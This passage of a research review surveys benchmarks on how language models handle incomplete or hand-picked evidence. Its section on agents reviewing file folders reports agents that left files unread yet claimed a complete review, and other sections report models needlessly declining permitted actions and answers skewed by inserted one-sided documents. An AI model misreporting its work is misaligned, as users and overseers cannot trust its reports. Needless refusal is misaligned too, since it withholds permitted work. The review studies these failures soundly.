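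| Model and prompt | Over-closure | Under-closure | Both members of a pair correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, basic | 37.2% | 21.6% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, rule and reasoning | 27.9% | 4.4% | 68.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, basic | 40.8% | 11.8% | 47.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, rule and reasoning | 12.4% | 7.8% | 79.8% |
| Gemma-4-12B, basic | 76.0% | 0.9% | 23.2% |
| Gemma-4-12B, rule and reasoning | 24.8% | 4.9% | 70.9% |

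Random guessing would get both members right in 25% of pairs, so Gemma did slightly worse than chance with the basic prompt. With that prompt, all three models tended towards over-closure, treating a list as complete without good reason.

The models were better at noticing that a source covered too narrow a subject than that it covered the right subject incompletely. With the basic prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 69.0% of pairs right when the inadequate source fully covered a narrower subject, such as one track of the conference, but only 26.1% when the source was partial. A selected set of papers is more like the partial source, because it covers the right subject but leaves out some of the evidence.

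Models did worst when the text only implied how complete the source was. In one pair, for example, the titles came from either the "master index" of the proceedings or the "highlights digest". Across the four main prompts, models answered correctly 82% to 100% of the time when the source was implicitly complete, but only 0% to 28% when it was implicitly partial.

Min and colleagues conclude that models often recognise complete sources but mistake partial ones for complete. This may overstate how well the models recognise complete sources. With the basic prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "no" for 96% of the implicitly complete sources and 87% of the implicitly partial ones. Qwen answered "no" for about 87% and 75%, and Gemma did so every time. The models were mostly right about complete sources because they usually answered "no" for both kinds, and they barely distinguished a complete source,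 such as a master index, from a partial one, such as a highlights digest.

All three models could draw the distinction when the text explicitly stated what the source covered. With a prompt that included the rule and step-by-step reasoning, each got at least 94.9% of those pairs right, but only 6% to 15% when the coverage was implied. In another condition, each model wrote down what the question and the source covered before deciding. When the decision was wrong, the first mistake was most often in the description of the source.

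The labels in these implicit cases come from the dataset's design, not from human readers, and some are debatable. A person might be unsure whether an "activity feed" lists everything. Treating a highlights digest as complete is much harder to defend, because the name indicates that somebody chose what to include.

Telling the models to answer "unknown" when in doubt mostly replaced one error with the other. Compared with the rule alone, this advice cut Qwen's over-closure from 26.9% to 13.0% but raised its under-closure from 13.2% to 30.6%. The same would happen with supplied papers if a developer simply told a model to be suspicious of every set.

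Min and colleagues also used real conference proceedings and drug labels. The results varied more, but partial lists of titles remained at least as hard for the models as complete lists that covered too narrow an area. With the basic prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly answered "unknown" for 20.3% of the partial lists and Gemma for 0.8%. Qwen did so for 73.7%, but it also answered "unknown" for most of the complete lists.

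The models had to choose one of two labels using only the evidence provided, so the test does not show whether they would volunteer a warning. The results are more worrying in one respect because the prompt told the models to decide whether the absence justified a "no", a hint that someone who attaches five papers does not give. But all three models were small, and larger ones may do better.

The opposite error appears when the prompt explicitly states the rules for missing information. In *ClosureBench*, Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi (2026) gave models short sets of facts and told them which kinds of record were complete. In one example, a service needs deployment approval, and the facts do not mention any. If the approval records are complete, the service has no approval; otherwise, it is impossible to tell whether it does.

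Two DeepSeek V4 models and Mistral Medium 3.5 answered "unknown" every time the relevant records were incomplete. But when the prompt named certain records as complete and the question depended on one of them, the models were right only 50% to 62% of the time, because they often still answered "unknown". When they had to choose an action instead, the three models asked for more information in over 20% of the cases where the records already justified a refusal. Whether a model wrongly treats a record as complete or as incomplete therefore depends on the model and on how the text presents the record.

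On the scenarios where the rules changed the answer, Llama 4 Maverick got every version right 99.3% of the time. The same model averaged 40.2% on AbsenceBench, so a model can be poor at finding deleted text and still reason well about completeness when the prompt supplies the rules.

### Records with restricted sections

In many organisations, the person asking a question may have access to only some of the files, and the model working for that person has the same limit. *Partial Evidence Bench* (Tallam, 2026) tests whether models report this limit. Its 72 tasks cover company acquisitions, compliance audits and security incidents. Each task has six invented documents, one of which contains a fact that matters to the answer. In 58 of the tasks, the model cannot see that document.

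One task asks whether a company should go ahead with an acquisition. An adviser's memo, an update and a public note all suggest that it can, with some caution. The hidden document reveals an uninsured liability that should stop the deal. The model isn't given this document, but a progress tracker among the visible files includes a note that restricted internal sections are excluded.

Tallam mainly measures how often models fail on incomplete tasks, where failing means giving an answer that appears complete and doesn't correctly report the gap. A simple program that answered from the visible files and ignored the restriction failed on every incomplete task. Claude Haiku failed on six of the 21 incomplete acquisition tasks (28.6%) and GPT-4o on one (4.8%), while Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and a small Llama model failed on none of these. No model failed on the audits, and none of the three Claude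 models failed on the security incidents.

These results look much better than those from CROWN-QA, probably because the tracker explicitly shows the gap. A model could also avoid ever failing this measure by calling every record incomplete, as long as it described the gap correctly. Claude Haiku was sometimes too cautious on the security incidents, where it refused to answer 21.4% of the time when a partial answer was acceptable. The models were worse at describing what was missing, and their descriptions scored between 0.35 and 0.74 out of 1 on the acquisition tasks.

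Models seem fairly good at passing on limitations in the evidence when someone states them, but a user who has picked out favourable papers is unlikely to mention the others.

### Gaps that agents leave themselves

Sometimes the user supplies everything and the model reads only part of it. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave folders of files to agents (models that use tools to work through a task in many steps) and asked them to review the files for one of five purposes, such as checking mathematical proofs or deciding whether software was ready for release. They tested twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, both from 2026. Every folder fit in each model's context.

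A file counted as read if a single line found only in that file reached the agent through its tools. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. The final report falsely claimed a complete review in 52.8% of those incomplete runs and did not disclose the gap in another 27.5%. In total, 80.4% of incomplete runs were misleading, ranging from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. More capable models from the same company were no more honest about gaps.

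Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for runs that read at least part of every file. Agents covered more files when they were required to share the work among several copies of the model, but 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete did not disclose the gap.

These agents had a list of files to read and a record of which ones they had opened, so they did not have to infer that unseen evidence might exist. They were also asked to report how they had scoped the review. The results don't prove that they failed to notice the unread files, because an agent could notice them and leave them out of the report. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that make a task look finished, but they did not test this. They also made the tasks demanding on purpose because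 simpler folders did not reliably produce the behaviour, so 67.9% is not an estimate for everyday use.

An agent that behaves this way can turn a complete set of papers into a selective sample. If a user supplies all twenty studies and the agent opens eight, its answer is based on only the eight it chose. The user knows the set was complete, so they have no reason to doubt the answer.

### Looking for the missing facts

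A model that notices a gap in the evidence can also try to fill it. *EpiSEM-Bench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 300 tasks in which an agent must decide whether to carry out a request. In one task, a user asks the agent to pay a $42,800 bill. The person who approved the payment has a limit of $30,000 in one version and $50,000 in the other, so the payment is allowed only in the second.

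Zhang and colleagues then removed facts such as the limit from what the agent's ordinary tools returned. The remaining information was all true. In some runs, the agent could also call an audit tool that returned all the missing facts. The first three columns below show the share of tasks in which the agent carried out a prohibited action at least once. The last column shows how often it obtained the missing facts and then acted correctly in both versions of a task.

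| Model | All facts shown | Facts missing | Facts missing, audit tool available | Checked and acted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 3.0% | 21.0% | 3.0% | 30.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.3% | 33.3% | 15.3% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 4.0% | 45.7% | 9.3% | 58.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 12.0% | 53.7% | 20.3% | 42.0% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 75.7% | 88.3% | 87.7% | 0.0% |

The second column exaggerates the harm from missing facts. Zhang and colleagues tried several omissions on most tasks and counted a task as failed if any omission led to a prohibited action, so the agent had more chances to fail than when it saw all the facts. GPT-6-Luna failed 7.9% of the time on average across the omissions tested. The evidence that the audit tool helps is stronger, because when the same facts were missing, all ten models took prohibited actions on fewer tasks with the tool than without it.

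These tasks also make it fairly clear what to look for. An agent about to pay a large bill can work out that it needs the approver's limit, and a single query returns every missing fact. A model given five papers has no such cue to think of the unseen trials, and a search may find only some of them. The tests include only small, fast versions of the two best-known model families, whose larger models may check more often.

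Many agents never checked. When the audit tool was available, Qwen3-14B, an older model, completed 94.7% of the permitted requests, but it recovered the missing facts first and then completed the request without an invalid step in only 15.4%. It usually went ahead without checking, which was right only because the requests happened to be permitted. Other agents checked and then acted badly. MiMo-V2.5-Pro used the tool much more often than it then handled a prohibited request correctly.

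GPT-6-Luna had the opposite problem, often declining permitted actions, although it was the best of the ten models at avoiding prohibited ones when facts were missing. With the audit tool, it handled only the prohibited version of a task correctly more often than it handled both versions correctly. A model that responded to supplied papers in this way would keep expressing doubt even after the user had shown that nothing was missing.

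## Whether models question a selected set of research papers

No published experiment appears to have given a model a hand-picked set of research papers, let it answer freely, and counted how often it questioned the selection. The closest studies test skills needed to read such a set carefully. They measure whether models reach the same conclusions as medical reviewers who read the same studies, how much a flattering abstract sways them, and how much they revise their conclusions after each new result. None varies how the papers reached the model.

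### Two layers of selection

The papers a user supplies have usually gone through two rounds of selection. Publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than negative ones, affects which papers are available, and the user then chooses among those.

Publication bias can be large. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, cites a study in which 96% of 152 standard psychology papers reported a positive result, compared with 44% of 71 Registered Reports, which journals commit to publishing before anyone has seen the results. Researchers may register riskier hypotheses, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Lee also cites a finding that researchers never wrote up about two-thirds of the null results in one group of publicly funded American experiments.

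Suppose the same thing happens in the running example, so that every positive study is published but only a third of the negative ones are. Positive studies then make up 81.8% of the published papers if the treatment works, instead of 60%, and 42.9% if it doesn't, instead of 20%. The chance that five randomly chosen published papers are all positive is 0.818⁵ = 0.367 if the treatment works and 0.429⁵ = 0.0145 if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 25 instead of 243, and the probability that the treatment works is 86% instead of 98%, even though the user didn't skew the set.

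If a user shows five positive papers whenever five exist, publication bias of this kind leaves the ratio at 2.7, because the user would have left out the missing papers anyway.

Reviewers can check for publication bias by comparing published papers with a registry such as ClinicalTrials.gov, where researchers list a trial before they have its results. If reviewers find twenty registered trials and five published papers, they know that fifteen results are missing, but not what they were.

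Reviewers also check published studies for signs that others are missing. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a self-updating review of how well people and AI systems work together, uses the standard methods for this, which are a funnel plot, Egger's test and trim-and-fill. A funnel plot shows each study's effect size on the horizontal axis and its standard error, a measure of imprecision, on the vertical axis. Small studies are imprecise, so their results should scatter widely on both sides of the average. If small studies with disappointing results were not published, one side of the plot will have fewer points. Egger's test checks whether less precise studies report larger effects, and trim-and-fill estimates how many studies are missing and adjusts the average.

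Methods for detecting missing studies can disagree. For one of its two outcomes, *AutoAnalysis* found that smaller experiments reported larger effects, but trim-and-fill added no missing studies. *A Meta-Analysis of LLM Effects on Students across Qualification, Socialisation, and Subjectification* (2025) found the same pattern for two of its three outcomes. An uneven funnel plot can also have a cause other than missing studies, such as small trials enrolling sicker patients.

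A funnel plot would be of little use for five papers. *Comparative efficacy and safety of pharmacological interventions* (2026), a review of drugs for long COVID, ran Egger's test only where it had at least ten studies.

### Reaching a review's conclusions from its own studies

In a systematic review, experts search for all the research on a question, judge its quality and combine the results. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could reach the experts' conclusions from the same studies. Its benchmark, MedEvidence, has 284 questions from 100 reviews by the non-profit Cochrane. Each question asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same under one treatment compared with another, and comes with the abstracts or full texts of the relevant studies. The models wrote a rationale and then chose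 "higher", "lower", "no difference", "insufficient data" or "uncertain effect".

DeepSeek V3 did best of the 25 models, with 62.4% of its answers correct, and GPT-4.1 scored 60.4%. Three clinicians each answered 20 questions, taking about ten minutes per question, and averaged 71.7%. They gave only 60 answers in total, so their lead over the models could be due to chance. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well score higher.

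Models did worst when the reviewers had answered "uncertain effect", a label the models underused. One question compared daily COVID-19 testing with ten days of isolation for pupils and staff who had been in contact with a case. The reviewers had a single trial and called the effect uncertain, because about a fifth of the schools had no test data for staff and the estimate was imprecise. Every model got this wrong. DeepSeek V3 quoted the trial's wide margin of error and then concluded that there was no difference.

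Polzak and colleagues conclude that models lack scepticism towards weak findings. They also report that accuracy rose with the reviewers' confidence in the evidence, but this partly repeats the first finding, since the "uncertain" answers come mostly from weak evidence. Telling the models to grade each study's design before answering did not solve the problem, and it lowered DeepSeek V3's accuracy by nearly 20 points.

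Models also had trouble combining studies. In one case, three trials of cardiopulmonary resuscitation each found no significant difference between two methods, but the pooled data showed better survival with continuous chest compressions. A model answered "no difference" because that was the conclusion of all three papers. DeepSeek V3 was right on 92% of questions when every study individually supported the reviewers' answer, and on 41% when none did. DeepSeek V3 also judged which answer each study supported, so these figures partly measure its consistency with itself. But a model that tallies papers' conclusions will answer with a confident yes when given five favourable papers.

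MedEvidence cannot reveal selection neglect, because the reviewers had already searched for missing studies, so a model that treated each set as complete would usually be right. Models could ask about other evidence in their rationales, but the scoring used only the final label.

Other researchers have tested how models appraise single papers. *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* compared models' ratings of trials with Cochrane's. The overall ratings agreed for 57.5% or 70% of trials, depending on which version of the rating tool the models used. Agreement was 73.8% on the part of the tool that covers selective reporting within a trial.

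In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), human readers found 13 contradictions within papers on microbes and cancer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found only one of these, and the other models found none, but these two also found some that the human readers had missed. When judging a paper's integrity, models often cited its own declaration that the researchers had no conflict of interest.

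Such a declaration is some evidence, because funding is related to results. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) cites an analysis in which nutrition studies funded entirely by industry were seven times more likely to reach a favourable conclusion than studies with no industry funding. But researchers write their own declarations, which don't show who chose the papers for the user.

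### Spin in abstracts

An abstract is also a selection, since a trial produces many results and its authors decide which to put first. Medical researchers call it "spin" when this choice, or the wording, makes a treatment look better than the trial showed. A study of spin therefore comes closest to measuring how models respond to accurate but selected evidence.

Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, used 30 cancer-trial abstracts that suggested a benefit even though the trials had found no significant effect on their main outcomes. An earlier team had rewritten each abstract without spin and hidden the treatments' names. One original abstract reported that adding a second test to an examination of the cervix found more disease among women with mildly abnormal results. The rewritten version gave the figures for all the women, which showed no significant difference.

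The 22 models rated how likely each treatment was to benefit patients, on a scale from 0 to 10. Spin raised their ratings by 3.38 points on average. In the earlier team's study, it raised medical experts' ratings by 0.71 points. Every model was more susceptible to spin than the experts.

Some of the effect is reasonable, because the two versions of an abstract contain different facts and the rewritten one often states that the treatment was no better. But the experts read the same pairs of versions, so the different facts can't explain why models reacted nearly five times as strongly. Models may use more of the scale than people do, which would account for part of the gap.

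The models could often recognise spin. When Yun and colleagues asked whether an abstract contained it, the average model was right 67% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 97%. Yet even the models best at detecting spin rated treatments higher because of it. Asking a model to look for spin before rating the treatment cut spin's average effect on the rating from 3.38 points to 1.14, so many models could discount the abstracts but didn't do so unprompted.

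Spin also carried over into the models' plain-language summaries, although other models, rather than lay readers, judged the summaries. In a second test, with 150 abstracts from other fields, spin had a smaller effect on ratings, 1.99 points. GPT-4o had removed the spin from these abstracts, perhaps less thoroughly than the human editors, and no experts rated the abstracts. All the models in the study are now old.

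Pasting in abstracts instead of whole papers makes this problem worse. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had an OpenAI model rate the strength of the main claim in different parts of each article. Outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion.

Newer models show the same gap between recognising a problem and acting on it. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave models conflicting reports from two sources with different track records. They asked, in separate requests, which source had been more reliable and which report the models supported. They then swapped the track records and measured how much the models' choices changed.

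| Model | Identified the more reliable source | Change in choices after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points |

When other evidence is equal, a model should side with the source with the better record, so GPT-6 Sol's complete reversal is correct. GPT-5.4 barely used track records, but its choices depended heavily on whether reports came from independent evidence. Asking a model whether five papers look selected may therefore reveal little about how much it will discount them.

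### How far each result moves a model

Discounting is a matter of degree, so a test of it needs a standard for how much an answer should change. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) builds such a standard from published biological data. Each item in its benchmark, EDB-Bio, contains a hypothesis, for example that a certain drug reduces the activity of a certain gene in one kind of cancer cell. The model receives the results of up to 16 related experiments and estimates the probability that a hidden experiment, which tested the hypothesis directly, supports it.

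They scored the answers with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where 1 means supported and 0 means not supported. Lower scores are better. Half the hypotheses were supported, and a model that always answered 50% would score 0.25. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both from 2026, did not do significantly better than that. The models were better at ranking hypotheses, and when given one supported and one unsupported hypothesis, they rated the supported one higher about three-quarters of the time.

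The models' poor Brier scores are partly due to how the hypotheses were selected. Both models tended to give probabilities that were too low, but low probabilities would be reasonable for unselected hypotheses, since most drugs don't affect most genes. Igoe and colleagues had balanced the hypotheses so that half were supported, and the standard prompt did not mention this. Telling models to start from 50% made their probabilities somewhat more accurate but made them worse at ranking the hypotheses.

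A separate measure depends less on the starting point. The weight that a model gives to a new result is:

w = 10 × log₁₀(odds after ÷ odds before)

In the running example, five positive papers should carry 23.9 decibans of evidence if they were drawn at random, but 4.3 if the user shows positive papers whenever possible, a reduction of about four-fifths.

Igoe and colleagues compared the weights that models gave to results with how much the odds of a hypothesis being supported actually rose. If results that a model weighs at 10 decibans raise the real odds by only 5, the slope is 0.5 and the model overreacts. Every model had a slope below 1. Qwen3, a small open model, had a slope of 0.13 when it answered without reasoning first, so its updates were about eight times too large. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had slopes closer to 1.

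Training Qwen3 on similar items, with a reward for accurate probabilities, raised its slope to 0.89. Another trained version had the best Brier score, 0.177. When Igoe and colleagues trained that version on two fields and tested it on a third, its probabilities stayed on roughly the right scale but were much worse at separating supported hypotheses from unsupported ones.

They had no stake in the answer and chose the experiments in each item to vary in relevance. They leave conflicts of interest to future work. But a model that overreacts to ordinary results will be too confident about five favourable papers even if they are a random sample, so a test of selection neglect has to measure overreaction separately.

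### Publication bias in automated research

Some AI systems now search the literature, propose hypotheses and evaluate their own results. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, argues that such systems could turn publication bias from a slow drag on science into a fast failure. The argument starts from a quantity called the null result gap:

Δ = share of published hypotheses presented as successful − share that are true or replicate

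For psychology, Chauhan puts the first share at about 92% and the second at 36%, the proportion of 100 studies that a large project replicated. That gives a gap of 0.56. The estimated gaps for drug discovery and cancer biology are 0.60 and 0.35.

The replication results are data, but Chauhan acknowledges that the gaps are rough estimates. The gaps also reflect more than publication bias, because small samples and flexible analysis make studies fail to replicate as well. And one failed replication does not prove that the original finding was false.

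Chauhan argues that AI systems widen the gap, but does not measure this directly. The argument assigns a multiplier to each of three stages: 1.4 for searching, which tends to find papers that resemble the hypothesis; 1.3 for writing, which smooths over mixed results; and 1.2 for automated evaluation, which favours confident claims. Multiplied together, these give 2.18. Chauhan bases the figures loosely on related research, such as a study in which strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null results.

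Chauhan reports that the conclusion holds with smaller multipliers, but this follows from defining each multiplier to be at least 1. Their product therefore cannot represent a system that reduces the bias, as a real system might at some stage. Bakke and Heggelund's skewed searches, for example, hardly changed the overall verdicts of a fact-checking system.

Chauhan's main example is ego depletion, the idea that using self-control leaves people with less of it. An AI system that retrieved only the early papers would find consistently positive results, though a large study across many laboratories later found little support for the effect. Prior knowledge might protect a model here because that failure is famous, but it would not help with a null result that nobody published.

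There is better evidence that an agent's own searching skews what it reads. In *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), two models searched fixed pools of studies from medical reviews, with either the supporting or the opposing studies ranked first. Each study had a score from −1 to 1 for the direction of its evidence. Changing the ranking moved the average score of the studies the models opened by 0.24.

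They also built a correction that predicts the score of every study in the pool, then adjusts the total using records of how likely the agent was to open each study it read. For a publicly available research agent, this reduced the error in the estimated pool average by 60%. However, the correction happens outside the model and requires a list of everything the agent could have read, which doesn't exist when a user attaches five papers.

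Agents also favour some papers over others when they choose sources themselves. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), eleven models chose up to ten papers from random panels of thirty, and all of them strongly preferred certain papers. Eight human experts choosing from the same panels showed no comparable shared preference.

### How a direct test could work

Lee proposes an experiment that comes close to a direct test, but has not run it. Models would predict the outcomes of finished trials from ClinicalTrials.gov. Some would see only related trials that succeeded, some only related trials that failed, some both kinds, and some no related trials. Lee expects that seeing only successes will make predictions worse than seeing no related trials.

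The main measure would be how well models rank successful trials above failed ones. This could miss selection neglect, because favourable papers might raise every prediction equally and leave the ranking unchanged. The design also doesn't involve telling models how the context was chosen or counting any warnings they give.

A direct test would keep the same five positive papers and change only the information about how they were selected. The papers should describe invented treatments, so that the model can't draw on training data about them. The context would include the running example's starting probability and rates of positive results.

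| What the model learns about the five papers | Correct probability that the treatment works | Is a warning about selection justified? |
|---|---|---|
| They report every trial in the registry | 98% | No |
| A computer drew them at random from twenty registered trials | 98% | No |
| The sponsor shows five positive trials whenever the twenty include five | 40% | Yes |
| The user chose them from the twenty | Depends on the user's rule | Yes |
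| Twenty trials exist, with nothing about how anyone chose these | Depends on how often users pick favourable papers | Yes |

The last two conditions have no single right answer, but a researcher can check whether the model is consistent by asking it, in a separate conversation, how often users who send such a request pick favourable papers. If its estimate is 1%, and picking means following the sponsor's rule, its answer in the last condition should be about 84%.

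The model would first reply in its own words. Raters who do not know the condition would then record whether it said that the papers might not represent all the evidence. A general remark that more research is needed would not count. The score for flagging would be:

flagging score = share of replies with a warning when justified − share with a warning when not justified

A model scores 0 if it always warns or never warns. The fairest comparison is between the last condition and the first two. In the sponsor condition, a model could get credit for repeating information from the prompt.

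The researcher would ask for a probability only after the model had finished its reply, since the question might change what it wrote. The score for discounting compares two of the model's own answers:

discounting score = 10 × log₁₀(odds after random draw ÷ odds after sponsor's choice) ÷ 19.5

The number 19.5 is the correct difference in decibans, so a model that fully corrects for the selection scores 1 and one that ignores it scores 0. A model that answered 95% for the random draw and 85% for the sponsor's choice would score 0.27. A model that overreacts to evidence in general could get a misleadingly high score, so the researcher should also check its answer for the random draw against the correct 98%.

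The description of the random draw has to be true. Redrawing until five positive papers come up would amount to the sponsor's rule. The researcher could avoid this by simulating thousands of literatures, applying each rule once to each, and keeping every result. The treatment would then work in about 98% of the cases where a random draw gave five positive papers, and in about 40% of the cases where the sponsor supplied five.

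Another control would use five negative papers. If they are drawn at random, the probability that the treatment works falls below 1%. If a rival company shows five negative trials whenever it can find them, the probability should barely change, ending near 19%. A model that becomes more pessimistic whenever it reads that a company chose the papers would do well with the sponsor's papers and badly with the rival's.

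A more natural version of the test could use real papers included in Cochrane reviews. A researcher would choose a review whose trials disagree, give the model only the favourable trials, and compare its answer with the one it gives after reading all the trials. This version would have no exact Bayesian answer, but the review's conclusion could serve as a reference.

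## Whether knowing how documents were chosen changes the answer

A model may treat five favourable papers as representative only because nothing in the conversation mentioned how they were chosen. If so, a one-line warning about selection should fix most of the problem. But a model could also give the same answer despite the warning, either because it lacks the knowledge of how selection skews evidence or because it has that knowledge and doesn't apply it.

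Researchers have told models that their documents may be unbalanced, where each document came from, and what its writer stood to gain. Most of these experiments used false or unreliable documents. One experiment used accurate documents that favoured one side, so it is the most similar to the five papers.

### Adding accurate documents from one side

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, asked a RAG system 210 questions on 42 contested topics, such as whether shops should sell birth control over the counter. The system searched a large collection that already held roughly equal numbers of arguments for and against from ProCon, the debate website that MillStone also used. The researchers then added two to seven machine-written documents per topic, all favouring the same side. Two people checked 252 of the 588 added documents and found that ProCon's material supported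 every verifiable claim. Wu and Saxena's attack also used accurate but biased passages, but Yang and colleagues concentrated on remedies.

The system passed the five top-ranked documents to Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote an answer of three to five sentences. GPT-5 mini labelled each answer as in favour, against or neutral. The stance score for all the questions together was:

stance score = (answers in favour − answers against) ÷ (answers in favour + neutral answers + answers against)

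The score runs from −1 to +1, and leaves out refusals and blocked answers. It was +0.043 before Yang and colleagues added anything.

| Added documents as a share of the topic's ProCon documents | Score with favourable documents added | Score with hostile documents added |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4% | +0.115 | −0.129 |
| 11.9% | +0.230 | −0.197 |
| 14.4% | +0.297 | −0.234 |
| 18.9% | +0.373 | −0.325 |

A score of +0.373 means that answers in favour outnumbered answers against by 37 percentage points. Few added documents were needed to produce this result. At the highest share, the five documents that reached the model included, on average, only 1.7 added documents when these were favourable and 1.4 when they were hostile. Someone who supplies five hand-picked papers skews the evidence much more.

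As with MillStone, nobody can say exactly how far a good argument should move an answer on a matter of opinion. But the added documents reworked ProCon's own material, so they probably contained few new arguments. A reader who knew the whole collection would have had little reason to change their mind.

### Warning the model or changing the documents

Yang and colleagues tested two remedies. In one, they warned the model in the prompt that the documents might over-represent one position. In the same warning, they told it to weigh the strongest evidence on each side evenly and, on a contested question, to let the answer reflect that balance.

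The other remedy changed the documents. A small classifier labelled the top 20 search results by stance, and the system gave the model two in favour, two against and one neutral. If the top 20 contained too few of one kind, the system looked as far down as the 50th result. Yang and colleagues compared the remedies at the two highest shares.

| Added documents | No remedy | Warning only | Rebalancing only | Both |
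|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable, 14.4% | +0.297 | +0.167 | +0.053 | −0.005 |
| Favourable, 18.9% | +0.373 | +0.256 | +0.153 | +0.024 |
| Hostile, 14.4% | −0.234 | −0.215 | +0.048 | −0.034 |
| Hostile, 18.9% | −0.325 | −0.291 | +0.038 | +0.019 |

Most of the improvement in the score came from giving the model different documents. Rebalancing them moved the score 0.186 to 0.287 closer to zero, while the warning moved it 0.019 to 0.130 closer. With both, the score was 0.005 to 0.034 away from zero.

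The warning removed 44% and 31% of the deviation with favourable documents, but 8% and 10% with hostile ones. Yang and colleagues give no margins of error for the warning alone, so this difference may be due to chance. Part of the warning's effect may also have come from the request for a balanced answer, which a model can satisfy without accounting for how the documents were chosen.

The warning left out which side was over-represented and how the documents had reached the model. Adding it therefore tests whether a hint helps, not whether a model can use a known selection rule.

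Four other models showed similar shifts when 18.9% of the topic's documents were added ones.

| Model | Favourable documents added | Same, with both remedies | Hostile documents added | Same, with both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.370 | +0.063 | −0.424 | −0.034 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.318 | +0.045 | −0.095 | +0.019 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +0.435 | +0.053 | −0.353 | −0.005 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.495 | +0.058 | −0.314 | +0.043 |

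The remedies together clearly reduced the deviation in seven of the eight cases. The exception was Gemma with hostile documents, which had barely affected it even without the remedies. Yang and colleagues did not test the warning alone on these four models, so the warning might work better on one of them than it did on Claude Opus 4.8.

Varied documents were no substitute for balanced ones. Yang and colleagues also tried a standard method that picks relevant documents that differ in content, though such documents can still all argue for the same side. When hostile documents were added, this method included slightly fewer of them than rebalancing did (0.90 per question against 0.99), yet the score was −0.148, compared with +0.038 for rebalancing.

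### What a balanced score leaves out

The prompt in every condition told the model to use only the retrieved documents and not to call them insufficient, refuse, or ask for more information. A model that took the warning seriously could therefore only reweigh the five documents. It could not add a missing argument from its own knowledge or tell the user that one side was poorly represented. The warning might have more effect in an ordinary conversation, but the experiment cannot show whether a model would then flag the problem.

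A score of zero also doesn't show that a model's answers are correct. A model that was strongly in favour on half the questions and strongly against on the other half would score zero, even if it was wrong every time. Equal space for both sides is a reasonable aim for the questions Yang and colleagues chose, which have no single accepted answer, but not necessarily for questions such as whether a treatment works.

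Suppose that a system had access to all twenty studies in the running example and used the same quota to give the model two positive studies and two negative ones. Each positive study multiplies the odds that the treatment works by 3, each negative one halves them, and a neutral document leaves them unchanged. A model that treated the four studies as a random sample would multiply its starting odds by 3² × (½)² = 2.25, which gives a probability of 36%. It would get 36% whether five of the twenty studies were positive, when the full record implies 0.2%, or twelve were, when the full record implies 99.8%. Because the quota selects studies by their results, the selection does not show the proportion of positive studies, which the model needs.

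Rebalancing also requires access to the missing documents. The system had a collection to search, but when a user attaches only five positive papers, the model has no others to add. A model with a search tool could look for the negative trials, but only the published ones.

The classifier makes mistakes too. On one question about electronic voting machines, it labelled two documents as hostile because of their harsh criticism, but they were criticising online voting in order to recommend the machines. The "balanced" set therefore had four documents in favour and none against.

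### Telling models where documents come from

Another approach is to tell the model about each document's source. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) had GPT-4o write documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fan fiction. Each document had a matching web address. They prompted models to judge the quality of their sources and ignore untrustworthy ones.

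In one task, the only document with an answer was unreliable, and the right response was "I don't know". In another, a reliable document gave a slightly different figure from the unreliable one. In a third, models wrote a factual summary from one reliable and one unreliable document, and a grader checked whether the summary included material from the unreliable one. These are the failure rates when the unreliable document was fan fiction and the reliable one, if any, was in the style of *Britannica*.

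| Model | Fan fiction only | Fan fiction against *Britannica* | Summary of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 24.3% | 29.5% |
| o4-mini | 96.7% | 2.3% | 33.5% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 2.8% | 48.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

o3 could evidently tell the sources apart, because it nearly always gave *Britannica*'s answer when they disagreed. When it had no better source, it took its answer from the story almost every time, against its instructions. A model given five favourable papers is in the harder of these two situations, because none of the papers disagrees with the others.

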